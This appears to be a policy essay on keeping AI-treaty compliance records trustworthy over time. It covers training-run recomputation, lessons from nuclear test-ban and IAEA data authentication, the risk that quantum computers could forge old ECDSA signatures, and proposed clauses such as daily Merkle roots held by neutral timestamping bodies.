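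Exact matches are also hard to get. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations affects the result. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so subtracting 100 million afterwards leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first, it gets 1. Thousands of GPUs may add their results in a different order each time, and the chips available in 2036 may round differently from those of 2028. The developer can force a fixed order, which slows the computation somewhat, and keep some old chips. Otherwise, the regulator has to accept small differences, which makes some cheating harder to detect.

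The regulator also has to see the weights, code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest using *trusted clusters*, small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. They note that developers could try to fool the test with specially designed code or data, and that reliably detecting this is an unsolved problem. For example, hidden code could add stored numbers to the weights, and the regulator's computers would run it and reproduce the false result exactly. Someone therefore has to inspect the code and data as well as run the test.

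Even a perfect match on recomputation covers only the run the developer declared. It can't reveal another model trained elsewhere, or show which chips did the work, what firmware they ran or which country they were in. A compliance log can include claims about all of these, so recomputation can replace only part of it.

Recomputation also can't show when a run took place, because the same code, data and starting weights give the same checkpoints in 2028 and in 2035. A developer that had broken a computing limit in 2028 could train a smaller model in 2035, when chips would probably be cheaper, and present its checkpoints as those of the 2028 run. The regulator could recompute every segment without finding an error.

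A copy of the weights held outside the company can fill that gap. If the developer released the weights for download in 2028, thousands of people may still have them, and the regulator can compare the last checkpoint with their copies. A forged training history would then have to end in exactly those weights, which would take the same sort of specially designed code or data. If the model stayed private, the regulator could look for a customer or cloud provider that received the weights, or their hash, at the time.

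## What does this mean for the records of an AI treaty?

A court can settle a dispute between a regulator and a company because both must accept its ruling. Two rival states often have no such court, and if a record helps one state's case, the other will suspect that state of faking it. Engineers working on nuclear treaties faced this problem long before anyone proposed an AI treaty.

### Making treaty data trustworthy

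*Verification of Arms Control Treaties*, from Sandia National Laboratories, describes an unattended seismic observatory that a US weapons laboratory built in the late 1970s, during talks on further limits to underground nuclear tests. A station that detects a country's nuclear tests usually has to be on that country's territory, so the *host* country could tamper with the readings before they reached the *monitor*, the country that wants them.

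If the station authenticates its readings with a secret key that it shares with the monitor, the host can't change them. But the monitor could use the key to invent a reading that shows a nuclear test. The host could also disown a genuine reading by accusing the monitor of inventing it, and other countries couldn't tell who was lying.

Sandia's Gustavus Simmons worked on a way to satisfy all of them. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, assumed that the sensors worked and that a cheat could only manipulate the data, for example by forging, altering or resending it. His solution joins two or more authentication channels, each contributed by a different participant. In a simplified version, the station would contain one sealed unit from the host, one from the monitor and one from a neutral country, and each unit would authenticate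 every reading with its own key. The scheme has these properties:

- Each participant has to trust only the part it contributed.
- Nobody has to keep any of the data secret from the others, so the host can see everything the station sends.
- A forgery will go unnoticed only if all the participants collude.
- No participant can weaken the others' confidence by acting alone. If the host published its own key, the monitor and the neutral country could still rely on theirs.
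- An outside arbiter has logical grounds for accepting the data.

If the channels in this design used classical signatures, an attacker with a quantum computer could calculate every participant's private key. The attacker could then do alone what Simmons's scheme allows only all the participants together to do.

### Test-ban stations and nuclear inspectors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the largest monitoring network of this sort. *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System* (Pérez Campos, 2025) counts 170 seismic, 60 infrasound, 11 underwater-sound and 80 radionuclide stations, along with 16 laboratories, in 89 countries. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. Public-key authentication suits a treaty with many members because every member can check a signature without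 being able to make one. In *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, Craft then proposed a system for creating and distributing the keys.

The stations sign their data with ECDSA, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014). A security token at each station generates the key pair, and the operator sends the public key to a certificate authority. The international data centre in Vienna and members' national data centres check the signatures, and the Vienna centre excludes data that fail the check from event detection. The equipment sits in a locked cabinet or building with a switch that reports intruders. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background readings and compare its signals with those of other stations.

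The comparison between stations would still work after a quantum break. A large explosion shakes instruments in many countries, so if a forger added one to a single station's old data, the other stations' data would contradict it. National data centres also receive the data at the time, and any copies they archive could be checked against a forged version. Those copies would be useful after an ordinary accident too, since Sudakov (2025), in *Disaster Recovery in the CTBTO*, warns that a disaster could destroy some or all of the main computer centre in Vienna. An AI data centre's log can't be compared with records from other sites in this way, because chips elsewhere don't register a training run.

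The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, receives data from devices inside nuclear plants. Coram, Hymel and colleagues, in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, describe a monitor that Sandia developed for containers of such material. It has a fibre-optic loop that breaks when someone opens the container, and it then sends a message to the inspectors. The message has to cross the plant operator's network, and the design treats the operator as an adversary. Sandia developed the device in four generations:

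| Generation | Change | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor and inspectors share secret keys, loaded by hand | Anyone who obtains the keys can forge messages |
| 2 | Monitor makes its own signing key and destroys it if someone tampers with the device | The operator could swap the public key in transit |
| 3 | A device controlled by the inspectors signs each monitor's public key | That device's own key becomes critical |
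| 4 | Temporary keys protect the encryption | Old signatures get no equivalent protection |

The temporary keys stop someone who later extracts a monitor's permanent private key from reading old messages. But that person could still sign fake messages and backdate them. A quantum attacker who calculated the key of the inspectors' signing device could also invent monitors that never existed, just as a chipmaker's key would let someone invent chips.

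In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, Mukhortova and Afonin compared ECDSA signatures with HMAC, which hashes each message together with a shared secret key, for use in test-ban inspections. HMAC is faster and, unlike ECDSA, resists quantum attacks, but it can't show an outsider who made a message, because both sides have the key. They suggest HMAC for large volumes of routine data and digital signatures for critical evidence. If those signatures are ECDSA, someone with a quantum computer could forge the most important evidence. They note that only special signature schemes resist quantum attacks.

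Neither organisation appears to have published a timetable for adopting quantum-safe signatures, though people around both have discussed quantum computers for years. An IAEA symposium included a five-minute talk, *Quantum Computers and Preparing Future-Proof Encryption* (2018). *Quantum Information Science And Its Implications For International Safeguards* (Gariazzo, Poczatek et al., 2021) assessed whether quantum computers could break each data-security method that the IAEA prescribes, and made recommendations for historical, current and future data. But it was a study by two US laboratories, not an IAEA decision. The agenda for CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a course that the test-ban organisation scheduled for April 2026, covers making key pairs and installing certificates but doesn't mention quantum-safe signatures.

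*Applicability of Quantum Technologies for the Enhancement of the CTBTO Verification Activities* (Sarmusokov, 2025) suggests protecting monitoring data with quantum cryptography. This can secure data in transit, but it doesn't leave evidence in an archive that a later reader could check. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes quantum technologies as a relatively new topic in multilateral nuclear disarmament talks and expects nuclear systems to change slowly.

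### Which layers of AI verification need old signatures

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers for verifying an AI agreement, each of which could eventually verify compliance on its own. They cover work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. A state would have to show that its declared work followed the rules, that its known data centres did no undeclared work, and that it had no hidden ones. Judging by how the layers work, a quantum break would affect their old evidence as follows:

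| Layer | Old evidence | Effect of a quantum break |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs that the chips signed | Severe, unless someone independent dated the logs |
| Network taps between chips | Stored recordings of traffic | Severe if the inspected state kept them, small if the inspectors did |
| Power meters and other sensors | Stored readings, and reruns of the work | The same for the readings, none for the reruns |
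| Whistleblower programmes | Testimony and copied files | Signed files lose value |
| Interviews with staff | Testimony | None |
| National intelligence | Agents' reports, intercepts and stolen files | Signed files lose value |

Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any verification layer, but those features are also the most exposed to a break in classical signatures. Such a break would make the layers less independent too. Someone who recovered a chip's key could forge its log and then forge a matching file for a supposed whistleblower to leak. An arbiter might think one source confirmed the other when both came from the same forger.

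The leading proposals concentrate on dangers other than retroactive forgery. Baker and colleagues' summary lists research problems such as secure start-up, tamper-proof enclosures and detecting deceptive code, but not quantum-safe signatures, though their appendices have longer lists. The main threats in Ansari's summary are more efficient algorithms, training spread over several sites, and disputes over sovereignty. He also finds that the mechanisms treaties need most, such as on-chip metering, are the least mature. Designers therefore have time to build quantum-safe signatures into them from the start.

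Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should be tamper-evident, like the IAEA's equipment, rather than tamper-proof. This is a good standard for archives too. A treaty can't stop a quantum attacker from making a false record dated 2027, but it can ensure that the record would contradict copies held elsewhere.

Petrie and colleagues would make their monitoring processor updateable. For example, it could require new firmware every three months and stop the AI chip from working until the firmware was installed. Treaty members could use an update to introduce quantum-safe signatures if the processor had enough memory and power to run them. However, an attacker who could forge the signature on an update might change the rules on every chip, so updates would need quantum-safe signatures from the start.

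### A dispute in 2034

Suppose that states A and B agreed in January 2027 to use no more than 10²⁵ operations on any training run and, optimistically, that their AI chips already signed a daily statement of their work. In 2034 A publishes statements from 10,000 of B's chips, all with valid ECDSA signatures, showing a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the run would have taken about 87 days. A claims that a defector copied the files in 2027, and B claims that A forged them.

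| Who has a quantum computer | Could A have forged the statements? | Could B discredit genuine ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not by breaking signatures | Only by persuading people that A has a secret machine |
| A only | Yes | Yes, if others know or suspect what A can do |
| B only | No | Yes, by forging statements that show the same chips doing permitted work |
| Both | Yes | Yes, in either way |

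Even if neither state has a quantum computer, A might be able to cheat. If the chipmaker has its headquarters in A, the government could order it to certify chips that never existed. B could respond by comparing the serial numbers with its purchase and customs records.

At one to two hours per P-384 key, a single quantum computer would take 14 to 27 months to recover the keys of 10,000 of B's real chips. This is slow but possible for a government that had been planning the accusation.

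In practice, the arbiter wouldn't know which row of the table applied, because a state with a quantum computer would probably hide it and a state without one couldn't prove that it had none. The arbiter would have to estimate q, the chance that A could forge the statements.

Suppose the arbiter initially thinks there is a 20% chance that B carried out the run. If B did, there is a 30% chance that A would have obtained genuine statements. If B didn't, there is a 50% chance that A would publish false ones if it could make them. Ignoring the possibility that A forged evidence of a real run, the chance that B is guilty is now

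(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 × q)

The result is 94% if q is 1%, 60% if q is 10%, and 23% if q is 50%. So once the arbiter thinks there is a 50% chance that A has a quantum computer, 10,000 valid signatures barely change its initial view.

Now suppose that since January 2027 each state has sent the other a daily Merkle root covering all its chips' statements. The arbiter asks B to open its log for the 87 days and checks the log against the roots B sent in 2027.

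- If the log contains A's statements, B committed itself to them when nobody could forge the signatures, so B can't deny them. It makes no difference who has a quantum computer in 2034.
- If the log shows the same chips doing permitted work on those days, A's statements are probably false.
- If the chips are missing from the log, B has to explain where they were.
- If B refuses to open the log, the treaty can count the refusal as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation has a similar presumption against a state that won't cooperate.

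A could also have protected the defector's files by including their hashes in its own daily root in 2027. It would now be able to prove that it had the files at that time, and the root would not have revealed the leak.

However, the method has a flaw if only A and B hold the roots. A could claim that B sent a different root in 2027 and, if B had signed its messages with ECDSA, forge B's signature on it. If B had used a quantum-safe signature, B could deliberately leak its own private key and accuse A of using it. The method would then fail Simmons's test, because one party acting alone could weaken everyone else's confidence, so a neutral body has to hold the roots as well.

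### Clauses for the treaty

The outcome in 2034 depends on what the two states agreed to in 2027, so the treaty has to set rules for records from the start.

Each state should send out a signed root at the same time every day, covering an entry from every registered chip, including idle ones, so that a missing chip is obvious. With SLH-DSA-256s signatures, the messages from 20 states would take up about 220 megabytes a year. The records behind the roots need more space. Ten years of hourly records from 100,000 chips, at 10 kilobytes each, would fill about 88 terabytes, or five large hard drives for each copy.

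A root reveals very little if the state adds random bytes to each entry and hides the size of its log. Secrecy becomes difficult when an arbiter has to open the log. The CTBTO's treaty text offers a partial model, since it obliges members to protect information they receive in confidence. The arbiter would also learn less if the chips signed only a claim that each run stayed below the limit. The clause can't detect unregistered chips or hidden data centres, which have to be found through satellite images, intelligence and sales records.

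Several bodies under different governments should receive, stamp and keep the roots. Suppose A and B choose two each and agree on three neutral ones, and the arbiter accepts a root if four of the seven have it. If A's government controlled its two bodies, it would still need the help of two neutral ones either to establish a false root or to block a genuine one. Requiring four copies is more balanced than requiring five, because with five A would need all three neutral bodies to establish a false root but only one to block a genuine one.

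The national institutes that already keep official time would be good candidates. Their main costs would be staff, audits and secure premises, and they would see only hashes. A government could still pressure a neutral body, and the states may struggle to agree on which countries are neutral.

The treaty should make the stamping bodies responsible for renewal, because a state might choose to let evidence against it expire. Once a year, each body would put a new stamp over everything it holds, using at least two types of quantum-safe signature. Restamping costs little and reveals no new information.

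Any state should also be able to demand an extra renewal within 30 days without giving a reason. An intelligence agency that learned of a secret break would want to protect its country's evidence without revealing what it knew. The demand would be a clue, but states could disguise it by occasionally asking for renewals they didn't need.

The treaty text should set a cut-off date for ECDSA records, ideally the end of 2030. A state could meet the deadline by submitting a single Merkle root covering all its old files to a timestamping body.

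States would have reasons to manipulate the deadline for submitting classically signed records. A state with a secret quantum computer would want it later, and one that feared a leak would want it earlier. The treaty should therefore allow members to vote to bring the deadline forward, with 60 days' notice, but never to postpone it. The notice period would give honest states time to submit everything they had. A forger could also use that time, but would have to make the false records before knowing what future disputes would be about.

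A cut-off for old records doesn't cover new records from ECDSA-only chips that are still running in 2031. A same-day stamp protects those records only until someone can forge a chip's signature in time for that day's stamp. The treaty should set a date for retiring these chips or require network taps and power meters around them.

Finally, the treaty should let records that missed the cut-off justify questions or an inspection, but not a finding of breach unless independent evidence supports them, such as a rerun of part of the training. A record that harms the state producing it should still count in full, because a state has little reason to forge evidence against itself.

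This rule creates a secrecy risk, because A could forge a record just to get its inspectors into B's most advanced data centre. Any inspection that relies on an unprotected record should therefore need approval from a neutral panel, and the treaty could limit how many each state may request in a year. These inspections would probably cost more than all the other record-keeping combined, so states have a good reason to submit their records on time.

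### The proposal for space records

Satellite operators have a similar problem, since a dispute in 2037 may depend on data that a satellite signed with ECDSA in 2026. The Space Review's *Who will believe the space logs in 2040?* proposes protecting the data in three steps:

1. The operator signs each new record with both a classical and a quantum-safe signature.
2. It links the records in a hash chain, and each link names the algorithms used.
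3. At intervals, perhaps once a year, it seals a summary of the whole chain with a hash-based signature such as SLH-DSA.

The article also calls for the UN's space committee to take up the integrity of records and for operators to tie their plans to NIST's 2030 and 2035 deadlines. It reports that a prototype sealed over 600 records a second on one processor core. A fleet of 100,000 AI chips reporting hourly would produce about 28 records a second, so the same software could easily keep up.

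The practice of naming algorithms is worth copying in an AI treaty. A reader in 2036 would know how to check each record, and a forger couldn't pretend that an entry had used a weaker algorithm without changing the chain.

But under the proposal, no outside party receives the annual summary. The operator holds the quantum-safe key, so it could rewrite its records from 2026 and sign a new summary with an old date. The article claims that if lattice-based signatures failed, the assurance would depend only on a hash function, but that is true only if someone other than the operator already has the summary. Sending daily roots to several governments would meet this condition, and would also give an operator only a day to rewrite its records instead of a year.

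The article also treats ECDSA records as forgeable after 2035, when NIST disallows ECDSA, although NIST's date is not a forecast of when forgery will become possible.

Space and AI records also differ in what other evidence survives. The article points out that nobody can measure an old orbital event again, whereas a regulator can rerun part of a training run. But many countries track satellites with radar and telescopes, so a false record of a manoeuvre may contradict their observations. Nobody outside a data centre can observe its chips as directly, so early copies of the records matter more for an AI treaty.

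### Would old records matter much?

Some diplomats may see all this as excessive, because treaties don't work like court cases. The test-ban organisation supplies data but leaves its members to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. Baker and colleagues explain that the IAEA refers apparent breaches to states for enforcement, mainly by reporting them to the UN Security Council. In both systems, governments weigh many kinds of evidence along with their own interests, and no single signature decides the result. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded in 1985 that only negotiation over a specific agreement can determine how much verification is enough.

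Old violations may also lose their importance. Ansari reports that the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If that trend continued, it would double 14 times between 2027 and 2034, an increase of about 16,000-fold. A run that broke the limit in 2027 would be tiny by comparison with those in 2034, and A would care far more about what B was training at that point. A could learn more about that from inspectors and power meters than from seven-year-old files.

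These are good reasons not to let a treaty depend on archived signatures. But an inspector who arrives in 2034 can't observe a training run that ended in 2027, and B may have deleted the model by then. The violation could still matter if B used that model to build later ones, or if A is deciding whether to trust B with a looser agreement.

Records also affect how states behave at the time. According to SIPRI, verification is meant to deter violations through a credible threat of discovery and to build confidence by demonstrating compliance. If a treaty relied on unprotected ECDSA records, a state planning a secret run in 2027 could expect the evidence to become deniable within a decade or so. An honest state also couldn't disprove an accusation based on forged records. If neutral bodies held the roots of its log, it could open the relevant part and answer the charge within days.

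If an AI treaty let inspectors visit every large data centre at short notice and leave instruments there, old records would mostly serve as a backup. But states are unlikely to give their rivals that much access to their most valuable AI companies, and the less access they allow, the more they will have to rely on records.
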